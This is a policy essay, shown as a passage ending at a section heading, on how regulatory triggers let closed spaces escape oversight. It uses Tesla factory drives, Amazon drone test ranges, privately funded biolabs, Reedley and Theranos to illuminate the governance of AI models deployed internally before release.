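# How private and closed spaces escape regulators, and what that means for AI used before release

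## What it means for a private space to escape a regulator

A company needs a state permit to test a self-driving car on a public road in California, but generally not to run the same car on its own land. Many safety rules similarly begin to apply when somebody sells a product, flies an aircraft in open air, takes public money or brings a machine near strangers. Work that never reaches such a point can stay outside the rules, however risky it is. This happens in aviation, in private laboratories and on company sites. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because developers test and use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and they never release some models.

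In January 2025 Tesla posted two videos of new cars driving themselves, with nobody inside, across the grounds of its factory in Fremont, California. InsideEVs, a news site, put the course at roughly 1.2 miles. Tesla needed no state approval because the cars stayed on its own roads, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Vehicles Drive Themselves Unsupervised From Factory To Semi Truck Loading* (2025). On a public street it would have needed a permit that it did not have. As of March 2025, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* listed Tesla as permitted to test with a safety driver. A year later Tesla still held only that entry-level permit, according to The Star's *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026).

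CleanTechnica's conclusion was its own inference, not a regulator's ruling, but the wording of the rules supports it. The version the California DMV adopted in April 2026 defines "testing" as operating an autonomous vehicle on public roads. The requirements to hold a permit and to prove that the manufacturer can pay five million dollars in damages both depend on that definition. "Public road" includes public off-street parking as well as streets and highways. Tesla published no map, and the drive seems to have started at a charging station outside a factory building. If that spot counted as public parking, the drive could count as testing under these rules.

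### Five kinds of trigger

The event or fact that makes a rule apply is its regulatory trigger. Most triggers belong to one of five kinds.

- Place: a self-driving car enters a public road, and its maker needs a permit.
- Transaction: a member of the public may ride in a Californian test car only if nobody pays for the ride.
- Funding: a government attaches safety conditions to a research grant, and they bind the laboratory that takes the money but not its neighbour, which runs the same experiment on private funds.
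- Purpose: the European Union's AI Act exempts systems that somebody builds and uses solely for scientific research, as Kwon and Casper note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026).
- Possession: a law on dangerous germs binds anyone who holds a listed one, whatever they want it for.

A closed space is any premises or computer environment to which one organisation controls access. Some regulatory triggers are much easier to avoid inside one than others. A company can avoid a place trigger by working on its own premises, a transaction trigger by not selling, and a funding trigger by using its own money. A purpose trigger is less clear-cut, because the company is usually the first to describe what its work is for. A possession trigger still applies in a closed space, because keeping a dangerous item there does not change who holds it.

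That makes possession-based rules a natural model for regulating private premises. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, looked for industries that resemble advanced AI in how fast, how widely and how irreversibly harm can spread. They focused mainly on biological agents and toxins, new chemical substances and new pesticides. A weakness of possession-based rules is that somebody has to know an item belongs on the list before anyone makes that item.

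### Coverage, visibility and containment

Three questions about a closed space are easily confused. Coverage is whether a rule applies to what happens there. Visibility is whether people outside the organisation can find out what happens there. Containment is whether harm that starts there stays there.

The three are easy to confuse because putting a product on the market tends to change them all at once. Legal duties commonly begin then. Kwon and Casper add that market entry also produces user reports, press coverage, analysis by researchers and scrutiny from competitors, none of which depends on the company choosing to disclose anything. And once outsiders have the product, its faults no longer affect only the people who made it.

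Still, each can change without the others. Suppose a chemical works stores a poison that the law lists, but the owner never declared it and no inspector has come. The law has covered the site since the first barrel arrived, even though no regulator has seen it. Or suppose a rocket company livestreams engine tests from its own land, in a country with no rule for rockets that stay on the ground. Anyone can watch the tests, but no regulator has authority over them. Tesla's factory drives were somewhat similar, since the company itself put the videos online.

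An inventor who crashes remote-controlled buggies at the bottom of a quarry he owns is subject to no rule, and nobody knows what he is doing. But nothing ever leaves the quarry, so it is hard to see what the public has lost. By contrast, a licensed virus laboratory is covered by rules and has an inspector in the building, but the virus still gets out through a torn air filter.

A remedy for one of these problems may not fix another. If the law were extended to the rocket company, the public would learn nothing new, because it can already see what the company does. A camera in the quarry would protect nobody. The law already covers the chemical works, but the regulator needs a way to learn about the barrels.

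### Four things people call "escaping oversight"

The phrase "escaping oversight" is just as loose. Sometimes it means that lawmakers considered an activity and chose to exempt it. Testing self-driving cars on a closed track looks like such a case. The California DMV forbids a manufacturer to test on public roads until it has tested the cars under controlled conditions that imitate the intended roads "as closely as practicable". The agency therefore expects companies to test elsewhere first, but its permit rules don't cover those places.

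In other cases, nobody intended the gap. Kwon and Casper find such gaps in recent AI law and trace them to assumptions inherited from the regulation of ordinary products: that development is over before deployment starts, that risk comes from outside users, and that duties should attach at market entry. Those assumptions work reasonably well for ordinary products but badly for software that a company uses for serious internal work while still building it. It can be hard to tell a gap from an exemption, because the text of a law may not show what its drafters intended. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is still an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers AI that a company uses only in-house.

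Sometimes a rule applies but nobody enforces it. Suppose a firm openly runs test cars on a public road every week without a permit and never hears from the agency. The law covers these tests, but the agency may lack staff, the penalty may be too small to be worth pursuing, or officials may not know which firms to look at.

Concealed lawbreaking is a separate case. If that firm drives at three in the morning and falsifies its logs, it is secretly breaking a rule that plainly applies to it.

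Calling all four "loopholes" suggests bad faith where a company may have done exactly what lawmakers wanted. It also makes it harder to choose the right remedy. More inspectors will not help if the activity is lawful, nor will a new statute if the firm already ignores the existing one. If an exemption is deliberate, the debate should be about whether the reasons for it were good and whether they still hold.

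### Why lawmakers exempt closed spaces

Private spaces escape regulators mostly for ordinary, respectable reasons. One is consent. A test driver, unlike a pedestrian, has agreed to the risk and been trained for it. (An employee's consent means less than it appears to, since their job may depend on it, which is one reason workplace safety law commonly applies on private premises.) Another reason is small scale, since a fault in three prototypes hurts fewer people than the same fault in a fleet. Stix and colleagues similarly expect small, specialised AI systems used in-house to pose little severe risk in most cases, and they limit their report to the most advanced systems. Small scale is less reassuring when a single item is dangerous, such as a vial of a lethal virus.

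Freedom of research is a third reason. Scientists will run fewer experiments if they need permission for each one, and officials are poorly placed to judge something that does not exist yet. Even Kwon and Casper, who want lawmakers to scrutinize in-house AI more closely, warn that a law with a badly defined scope could burden legitimate research.

Trade secrecy comes up often in discussions of AI disclosure. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue for much more openness but take its risks seriously. Figures on how a developer divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy, and a rival might learn of a new training run well before release. Details of safeguards could help someone evade them. They propose publishing high-level summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted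 third parties in confidence. If that works, secrecy is a much weaker reason for having no disclosure rule than for limiting who sees a report.

The best safety argument for regulating private spaces less is that someone has to find a product's faults before the public encounters it. California has built its system around this idea. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without a driver, before it can apply for commercial deployment. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). If the state regulated closed tracks as heavily as roads, manufacturers would have less reason to spend time on the tracks.

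Most of these reasons depend on an unstated assumption that any harm stays inside the private space. If people outside are also at risk, the consent of those inside does little to justify an exemption, and a test that can hurt the neighbours already exposes the public to danger. The AI evaluation group METR made this objection in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR argues that testing before release is a sensible centre for a safety regime if most of the danger comes from malicious customers or mass adoption, but that a powerful model can endanger the public before the developer releases it, because someone may steal it or employees may misuse it.

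### Frontier models, from training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, so a model can lose the label as newer ones arrive. A model is a huge collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training a model means adjusting its weights.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how AI is usually developed. After collecting and cleaning data, developers pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine the model in post-training, partly by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. They also connect the model to other software to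 make a usable system. For instance, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters.

Some tests examine what a model can do and how it behaves when given the chance. Developers run them in an evaluation environment, a computer system meant to be isolated from anything the model could harm. It might hold a copy of a company's network with invented files and accounts, where the model has to complete a task while testers record each step. The environment is roughly equivalent to the carmaker's track, though testers have to check that it is actually isolated.

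Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model for real work inside the organisation, whether or not the model is also on sale. The model might write the company's software, run experiments or produce training data for its successor. This differs from testing because the company relies on what the model produces. Stix and colleagues, like Kwon and Casper, reserve the term for systems available exclusively within the developer. Charnock and colleagues drop that condition, because a model that customers can also use may be doing safety-critical work in-house, but they count only work that materially shapes the developer's research, development or infrastructure. They seem right to reject "exclusively". An in-house copy may have permissions that no customer gets, such as changing experimental code or starting a training run, and it still has them when another copy is on sale.

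Release means making a model available to customers or the public through a website, a programming interface or downloadable weights. Many authors call this external deployment. Some systems may never be released. Stix and colleagues expect developers to use a growing number of advanced systems only internally, possibly for the systems' whole service life. Outsiders know little about systems used only internally, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

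In practice, development and use overlap. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has said that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", a remark that Charnock and colleagues quote. This overlap makes rules hard to draft. A regulator can define the point at which a car leaves the factory, but Kwon and Casper point out that a model can pass from experiment to daily reliance without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. Legislators in California and New York tried to specify such a point by referring to models that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defined the word.

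## Aviation test ranges: exemption by place

Tesla could drive its cars around its own factory without a permit, but a company in the United States generally can't fly a drone over its own field on the same terms. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, claims authority over outdoor flight whoever owns the ground below. Its list of drone myths, reprinted in sUAS News' *Busting Myths about the FAA and Unmanned Aircraft* (2014), includes the beliefs that the FAA has no control below 400 feet and that a business may fly freely over private property if it stays under that height. The agency answered the first by saying that it is responsible for the safety of the airspace "from the ground up".

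### Owning the land is not enough

The courts have not fully accepted the FAA's position. In 2015 two YouTube videos showed a drone firing a handgun in a wood and a drone roasting a turkey with a flamethrower. The FAA believed they came from Austin Haughwout and subpoenaed him and his father, who refused to answer. In *Huerta v. Haughwout et al* (2016), Jeffrey Meyer, a federal district judge in Connecticut, ordered both men to comply but doubted the agency's wider claim. He wrote that the FAA seemed to believe it had "regulatory sovereignty over every cubic inch of outdoor air", and that this was hard to reconcile with a statute about "navigable airspace". He also cited a 1946 Supreme Court decision that landowners own the air just above their land, at least as high as they can use it.

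Meyer did not have to settle the question, because an agency may investigate before it has shown that its rules apply. GAO, Congress's auditor, also treats the question as open, and its *Current Drone Legal Issues* notes that a federal court had questioned the FAA's authority over low flights above private property. Someone hovering a toy drone over their lawn might one day convince a court that the FAA lacks this authority, but a company planning thousands of flights at 160 feet would be unwise to count on that.

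The FAA states that Part 107, its rulebook for small drones, does not apply indoors. In June 2023, the University of Texas at San Antonio opened an outdoor cage for drone flights, made of telephone poles and wire netting. It is 150 feet long, 100 feet wide and 60 feet tall, and cost about $150,000. Christopher Combs, who directs the university's aerospace programme, told Magill (2024), in *University Employs Huge “Batting Cage” to Conduct Drone Test Flights*, that the enclosed air is not part of FAA-regulated airspace, so researchers can fly there without a drone pilot's licence. Wood (2023), writing for the university, also stated that the cage removes the need for pilot and drone certification.

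Neither statement is an FAA ruling, and the FAA says its rules apply outdoors, where the cage stands. Schroth (2016) reported that an aviation lawyer advising schools took the university's side, arguing that a drone in a netted structure is flying inside a structure and needs no exemption. That seems the better reading if the rules exist to protect other aircraft and people on the ground, because a netted drone can reach neither. But on that reading the netting puts the flight outside the rules, so a netted flight on rented land would be outside them too.

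A company that wants a waiver of the FAA's small-drone rules must apply even if it controls the land, but that control helps its application. *Public Law 118–63* (U.S. Congress, 2024) requires the agency to take account of the added safety when an applicant controls access to all the ground under the flight.

### How a test range relaxes the rules

The ordinary rules make it hard to test a new aircraft. According to *Free to Fly*, a guide by the law firm Adams and Reese, Section 44711 of the federal aviation statute forbids anyone to operate a civil aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate, or to serve as a pilot without a pilot's certificate. An airworthiness certificate attests that an aircraft is fit to fly, which is difficult to show for a prototype nobody has flown. Part 107 is less strict, but it covers only drones under 55 pounds, and one model Amazon has tested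 for parcel delivery weighs about 92 pounds at takeoff.

Test ranges are one way out. The governing provision is section 44803 of Title 49 of the United States Code (49 U.S.C. 44803), which Congress rewrote in May 2024. It works in steps:

1. The FAA designates a range, with a sponsor that runs it. There can be at most nine.
2. The sponsor approves a company to fly there.
3. The requirements of section 44711 then "shall not apply to persons approved by the test range sponsor", so the company needs neither certificate for its drone flights on the range.
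4. If the tests are hazardous, the sponsor can ask the FAA to restrict the airspace, which keeps other aircraft away.

The automatic exemption covers only drones. For other new kinds of aircraft, such as air taxis, the FAA must first authorise the testing, and it may waive section 44711 only to the extent it finds consistent with aviation safety. The drone exemption covers only section 44711 and the regulations tied to it. Adams and Reese conclude that a company would still seem to need separate FAA permission to fly a drone beyond its pilot's sight.

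The statute also requires the sponsor to keep flights within any airspace the FAA has set aside, prevent careless or reckless flying, write safety procedures for the FAA to approve, and directly oversee every operation. The section does not station a federal inspector on the range. The sponsor must keep detailed records, show the originals to the FAA on request, and protect the "proprietary technology, sensitive data, or sensitive research" of the companies that fly there. Nothing in the section lets the public see the records.

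The exemption depends on a place that the FAA has recognised, which the sponsor need not own. The Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma runs a range on more than 44,600 acres of its own land. But according to the FAA's *UAS Test Site Locations*, the North Dakota site has no physical range and works through partners, while Alaska's oversees ranges in sixteen states and territories.

An older version of section 44803 was in force during Amazon's crashes in 2021 and 2022. As printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, it allowed the FAA to waive section 44711 at a range but did not exempt anyone automatically. It also required range operators to protect the secrets of companies that used a range "without the need to obtain an experimental or special airworthiness certificate".

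An experimental certificate also allows an unproven aircraft to fly, and it does not depend on a test range. The FAA issues it to one aircraft at a time for a stated purpose, such as research and development, but the permission is still largely tied to place. The aircraft must stay within an area the FAA assigns until flights have shown that it is controllable and has no hazardous flight characteristics, and it must avoid densely populated areas unless the FAA allows otherwise. Federal operating rules also forbid the holder to carry people or goods for hire.

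In the 2024 rewrite, Congress moved the decision to approve a company from the FAA to the sponsors. This should make testing quicker, but a sponsor may want the business of the company it is approving. The FAA still approves the safety procedures and can inspect the records.

### Amazon at Pendleton

Amazon's delivery arm, Prime Air, has done much of its testing at a range in Pendleton, Oregon. Pendleton's working regional airport has operated the range since 2013, though an Amazon spokesman described the range as "a closed, private facility". Amazon needed federal permission to fly there. The FAA's *Environmental Assessment for Amazon Prime Air Drone Package Delivery Test Operations* (2022) lists two exemptions, numbered 18601 and 18602, and a certificate that confined the flights to a mapped area. Any expansion beyond that area would need another safety review. Amazon projected at most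 48 flights a day and about 12,000 a year, none after 10 p.m.

In a typical test, the drone simulated a delivery. It took off from a pad, flew a preset route at 160 to 180 feet, descended to about 13 feet to drop a package, and flew back. The FAA kept reviewing changes to this routine even after Congress created the automatic exemption. In *Amazon Prime Air Amendment to Operations Specifications (OpSpecs)* (2025), the agency considered letting Amazon use a newer drone, the MK30, for testing and operator training at Pendleton.

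Amazon's drones crashed at the Oregon test range almost every month between May 2021 and February 2022. Two public-radio reporters, Banse and Sierra, learned this from incident reports that their newsrooms had requested from the FAA (*Amazon drone deliveries nearly ready for prime time with Oregon crashes*, 2022). They counted ten crashes at the range since 2018 that were serious enough to report to the federal government, nearly all of them Amazon's. Amazon replied that the crashes involved a model it had since retired.

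The range's manager, Darryl Abling, called the number of incidents "a drop in the ocean" and said it would take a significant number even to reach a tenth of a percent of flights. His own figures suggest the rate was closer to that than he implied. He projected 15,000 to 17,000 flights for 2022, more than double the previous year's total, so there were fewer than 8,500 in 2021. At least eight Amazon drones crashed in roughly the year to May 2022, according to DroneDJ's *Amazon reportedly stalled FAA inquiries into delivery drone crashes*. Eight in 8,500 is about a tenth of a percent, though this is a rough figure because the periods don't match exactly. The flight total also includes other companies' flights, so Amazon's own rate was probably higher.

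In the most damaging of these crashes, in June 2021, a drone started a brush fire that spread over about 20 acres. A Bloomberg report quoted on Slashdot placed the burning field at the testing site. Even so, it was the clearest failure of containment at Pendleton, because a flight boundary cannot stop a fire from spreading.

FAA officials also had trouble investigating Amazon's crashes, according to public documents reported by Business Insider in May 2022 and summarised by DroneDJ. An Amazon representative postponed a meeting about one crash, citing a dentist's appointment. A month after another incident, the company had not supplied photographs and other information. In other cases, officials wrote, Amazon removed the wreckage before FAA staff could inspect it. An Amazon official called the account "misleading and inaccurate". Amazon's spokesman, Av Zammit, told DroneDJ that Prime Air had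 complied with all reporting and investigation requirements, and that crashes were to be expected because it used the range "to test our systems up to their limits and beyond".

Zammit's second point is fair, since a test programme that never breaks anything is probably not testing much. His first point does not quite answer the complaint, because a company can meet every formal requirement and still be slow to help if the requirements allow it.

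### The crashes of December 2024

On 16 December 2024, an Amazon MK30 drone dropped its package at a dummy house on the range and flew back to its landing pad. At 217 feet, it cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. Nobody was hurt in either crash, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carried Bloomberg's report.

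The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, listed the probable cause as an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to a copy of its record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that faulty readings from lidar, a laser distance sensor, had made the drones register a landing while still in the air. Earlier models had "squat switches", metal prongs that detected the ground, but Amazon had removed them from the MK30, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*. Amazon said it had found other ways to confirm contact with the ground.

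Bloomberg also blamed light rain for confusing the sensors, but the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day, according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The final report should carry more weight, and the software update is the better supported part of the explanation. Transport Topics' *FAA Probes Amazon Drone Crashes Near Phoenix* still repeated the rain claim in October 2025.

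Amazon began delivering to customers around Tolleson, Arizona, in November 2024. It continued for some weeks after the Pendleton crashes, then paused the service in January 2025 for what AVweb's *Two Amazon Delivery Drones Collide With Crane* describes as safety upgrades. Flying calls the pause voluntary. Awesome Capital's *FAA, NTSB probing Amazon over drone collision* (2025) attributes it to the two crashes, but Amazon said they were not the "primary reason". Deliveries resumed in March.

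### A crane in Arizona

On the morning of 1 October 2025, a crew in Tolleson set up a mobile crane by 8 a.m. to work on a roof, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings in Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. At 9:49 an Amazon MK30 drone flew into the crane. The crane operator stopped work and was examining the damage when another MK30 hit the same crane at 9:58, according to the NTSB record copied in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025).

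Both drones were substantially damaged, and a battery caught fire. The NTSB recorded no injuries, but The Washington Times (2025), citing local police, reported that one person was treated for smoke inhalation. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025) reports that Amazon paused deliveries in the area and said the next day that it would restart them on Friday, two days after the collisions, while both federal investigations were still open.

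The NTSB classed the first drone's flight as a cargo flight under Part 135, the rules for commercial carriers, according to the record copied in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025). The flights were not range tests, but the accident still shows a limit of range testing. At Pendleton Amazon knew the launch pads, routes and dummy houses in advance, whereas in Tolleson an obstacle appeared on the route within a couple of hours. Amazon designed the MK30 to detect and avoid obstacles, but testers on a range can check that it avoids a crane only if they think to put one there.

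In both accidents, a second drone repeated the first one's failure, four minutes later at Pendleton and nine minutes later in Tolleson. Drones of one model, presumably running much the same software, are likely to share a fault, but nobody grounded the second aircraft in time at either place. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that the crane collisions pointed to a "systemic problem". That seems a reasonable suspicion, though two collisions with one crane can't establish it.

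### What the range did well and badly

The Pendleton range served its main purpose, which was to keep falling drones away from people. The FAA described the site as runways, taxiways, grass and some farmland. In December 2024, two drones weighing about 80 pounds each fell from around 200 feet onto airport ground without hurting anyone. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) reported that the drones that crashed in Tolleson came down in separate parking lots and that a hazardous-materials team attended.

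Amazon also needed the FAA's permission to start, so the agency knew in advance where the company would fly, roughly how often and at what height. Tesla's factory roads are very different. A carmaker that needs no permit files no application with its regulator and may have no duty to report a crash, so outsiders may learn only what it chooses to post. Amazon's request left federal records that reporters could ask for.

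The range worked less well once something had gone wrong. The FAA depended on Amazon for photographs and meetings, and to leave the wreckage where it fell. This dependence is greater when the fault is in software. An inspector can find a cracked propeller at the crash site, but tracing a false altitude reading to a recent update requires flight logs and a history of the code, which the company usually holds. The current statute partly addresses this by requiring the sponsor to keep its own records. How much that helps depends on what the sponsor records, since a log of takeoffs and landings would not show why a drone switched off its propellers.

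The public learned about Pendleton late and mostly through journalists. Bloomberg reported in April 2022 on interviews with current and former employees, who complained that Amazon had put speed ahead of safety. The following month, Business Insider found the officials' accounts of delay in public documents. Banse and Sierra's count came from a records request. Details of the December 2024 failures became widely known in May 2025, when Bloomberg reviewed the NTSB's documents. Abling would not discuss Amazon or any other user of the range, which fits the legal duty to protect their data.

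None of this was necessary in Tolleson, where a crane operator saw the accident, police spoke to local television, and the NTSB announced its investigation the next day. The accident became public almost automatically because it happened among strangers. Residents of Lockeford, California, had the most reason to want the earlier information about the Pendleton crashes, because Amazon named their town in June 2022 as the first in America to get its drone deliveries. The reporters' count of those crashes came out later that month, when some residents were still finding out that the drones were coming.

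## Private laboratories: exemption by funding and by in-house use

Many US biosafety requirements are conditions of federal funding, so they do not bind a laboratory that takes none. A privately funded American company may not need any federal agency's permission to make a seasonal flu virus spread more easily in its own building, whereas Amazon needed the FAA's permission to test drones on a closed range in Oregon. Separately, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, for decades chose not to regulate most medical tests that a laboratory designed and used in-house, even though doctors treated patients based on the results.

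### Duties that come with federal money

The main American rules for genetic engineering are the NIH Guidelines, issued by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. They cover work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA that somebody has joined together or made chemically. The guidelines sort germs into four risk groups, from those that do not make healthy adults ill to those likely to cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually no treatment, and set precautions for each level of risk. A biosafety committee at each institution reviews the experiments.

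All this is a condition of funding, but an institution that takes NIH money for such research must apply the Guidelines to all its research of that kind, "irrespective of the source of funding". A professor whose genetic engineering is funded by a charity must therefore follow them if a colleague at the same university has an NIH grant for similar work. If the university does not comply, NIH can suspend or end its grants, or insist on approving projects beforehand.

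Those penalties do not affect a company that has no grants. NIH encourages such companies to comply voluntarily and has written special provisions to protect their trade secrets if they do. Some surely follow the Guidelines anyway to avoid infecting their staff, but NIH cannot force them to.

Funding also affects how much the public can learn about a laboratory. Institutions bound by the Guidelines must post the minutes of every biosafety committee meeting since June 2025 on a public website, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. People who live near a privately funded laboratory don't have access to such minutes.

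NIH now wants to replace the Guidelines. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover natural germs that cause human disease, as well as engineered ones, and would bind any institution that receives any NIH funding. This would close a gap at universities, since an unmodified virus can be more dangerous than a modified yeast. The draft would not cover laboratories without NIH funding. NIH asked for ideas on encouraging those laboratories to comply voluntarily, so it evidently does not expect to compel them.

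Other governments need not copy the funding trigger. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that applied the NIH Guidelines to all recombinant DNA work in the city, whoever paid for it. Many biotechnology companies still came to Cambridge. That is some evidence that applying binding rules to private laboratories would not drive them away, though having Harvard and MIT nearby presumably mattered more to the companies than the ordinance did.

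### The 2025 order and private money

In May 2025 President Trump's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* directed agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Such research makes a germ more harmful, for instance by helping it spread or resist treatment. Two days later NIH announced that it would no longer accept applications for this work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

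The order also gave the White House science office 180 days to put in place a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" gain-of-function work that receives no federal money. If the government lacked the legal power to carry out the strategy, officials had to draft legislation by the same deadline, at the start of November 2025.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) was released in July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends borderline proposals to an independent review body. In a footnote, the government concedes that stopping all such research would take further legislation, and leaves privately funded work to a working group that will explore the options. Eight months after a strategy for that work was due, officials still described it as forthcoming.

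The policy's requirements depend on who funds the experiment. If a federally funded experiment turns out to meet the definition, the researcher must halt it at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. If a university takes federal life-science money but pays for the experiment from another source, it must identify the work and report it once a year, but the policy only "strongly" encourages it to develop procedures for stopping the work. The policy similarly encourages a company with no federal money to set up equivalent oversight, and refusing may count against the company if it later seeks a federal grant or contract.

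The executive order may be stricter on universities. It requires grant recipients to certify that they are not involved in dangerous gain-of-function research or other risky life-science research "in foreign countries". If that phrase qualifies only the second kind of research, a university with a federal grant could not do dangerous gain-of-function work in the United States, even with private money. On either reading, the requirement does not apply to a company that never applies for a grant.

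Federal funding also determines who must follow the rules on buying synthetic DNA, which a laboratory can use to build or alter a virus. A White House policy of 5 November 2026 requires recipients of federal life-science money to buy only from certified suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. Privately funded laboratories can still buy from anyone, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. NTI notes that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen everybody, but those who sell only to private buyers have little reason to pay for screening.

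Some laboratories make their own DNA with a machine called a benchtop synthesizer, so no supplier sees what they make. Under the new policy, the machine must block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. This rule is unusual because it works inside a closed space without an inspector. Again, it applies only to buyers with federal money. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would make screening mandatory for all suppliers selling to US customers, according to AEI, a Washington think tank.

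Starting with funded research is defensible, because a president can attach conditions to grants without waiting for Congress. Most companies also have little commercial reason to make a virus more contagious, so public money probably pays for most of this work. But that is hard to check, because private laboratories have no duty to report theirs.

### The warehouse in Reedley

In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a small city in California's Central Valley, noticed a garden hose at an old warehouse. This led to the discovery of an unlicensed laboratory, according to *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The report records that local officials inspected the building in March 2023 and that county and state officials followed in April and May.

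They found thousands of vials with labels listing possible pathogens, including HIV, malaria and the virus that causes COVID-19. They also found nearly a thousand mice genetically engineered to mimic the human immune system, according to HazMat Nation, a trade site for hazardous-materials crews. A freezer marked "Ebola" held unlabelled silver bags.

The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) inspected the site but did not test the samples. It refused to test unmarked vials even though the city offered to pay, according to the congressional report as quoted by Townhall (2023), a conservative news site. The committee called this refusal "baffling" and said no law appeared to prevent the tests. The CDC said it had no authority to investigate or seize samples on its own, but the committee said a court order had given the agency authority, according to Newsweek (2023).

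The committee was investigating China as well as biosafety, so its account deserves some caution. A freezer labeled "Ebola" may not have held the virus, and nobody can now check because officials destroyed the samples without testing them.

Federal agents arrested the laboratory's operator, Jia Bei Zhu, in October 2023 on allegations that he had made and distributed misbranded medical devices and made false statements to federal agencies, according to Newsweek and the public radio station KVPR (2023). His companies dealt in diagnostic test kits. Although the warehouse was full of possible pathogens, the case was about products on the market and carried a maximum sentence of three years.

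Reedley is weaker evidence for a gap in the law than it first appears, because the operator concealed the laboratory and allegedly lied to officials. New conditions on federal grants would not have exposed a hidden business. But the committee had a point when it urged Congress to look for gaps in the statutes. The United States has no general federal licence for private laboratories that work with germs such as HIV or malaria, so the warehouse did not have to be on any register where federal officials could have noticed its absence.

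The case may not have been confined to one building. In early 2026, authorities searched a Las Vegas house believed to belong to the same man and found refrigerators and a freezer containing vials, along with containers of unknown liquids. State officials began removing the last material from the Reedley warehouse in November 2026, nearly four years after the discovery, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026).

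### Medical tests that stay in one laboratory

Zhu's companies ran into device law because they distributed test kits. A laboratory that invents a test and runs it only on its own premises is in a different position, because it receives patients' blood and sends out results but doesn't distribute the test. This is a laboratory-developed test, which the law firm Haynes Boone defines as one intended for clinical use that a single laboratory designs, manufactures and uses.

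Congress gave the FDA broad power over medical devices in 1976. The agency maintained that this power covered in-house tests but generally chose not to use it on them, a practice it called enforcement discretion. This made sense for a hospital laboratory that devised a test for a rare disease and used it on a few dozen local patients, whose doctors could ask the laboratory about the result in person. It made less sense as laboratories began to run in-house tests for patients across the country.

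Theranos, a California company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, used this practice extensively. It promised to run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. From 2013 it sold these tests to the public, mostly through Walgreens pharmacies in Arizona. Theranos designed its own analyser but did not sell it to other laboratories, so it treated its tests as laboratory-developed and offered nearly all of them without FDA review. It used that analyser for only about a dozen kinds of test and ran the rest on other companies' machines, some of which it had altered.

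Two groups of federal inspectors did have power to enter. One came from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which certifies clinical laboratories under a 1988 law, CLIA. That law applies to any laboratory that examines human samples and reports results for diagnosis or treatment, whoever owns the building or made the equipment. In late 2015, after a former employee complained, CMS inspectors examined the company's laboratory in Newark, California, and concluded that its practices put patients in "immediate jeopardy". The most urgent problem was a clotting test that doctors use to set doses of warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding. According to their report, the company's own analysers also failed 29 percent of quality checks in one month of 2014.

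The FDA also sent inspectors, but it had narrower grounds to act. Theranos collected blood in a tiny tube of its own design, which it shipped between states. In 2015 the FDA's inspectors classed the tube as an uncleared medical device. So the FDA acted first against the tube, which left the building, while the analyser that produced the doubtful results stayed inside and was in practice beyond the agency's reach.

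Inspectors had the power to enter the laboratory but could still miss part of it. According to John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed Theranos, a state inspector who visited in December 2013 saw a room of commercial machines but not the room downstairs where the company kept its own. CLIA inspections also examine how a laboratory operates, and CMS does not approve each new test before patients receive it. By the time CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate in July 2016, Theranos had sold tests to about 176,000 people in Arizona alone. It later voided or corrected roughly a tenth of their results.

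### The FDA's attempt to close the gap

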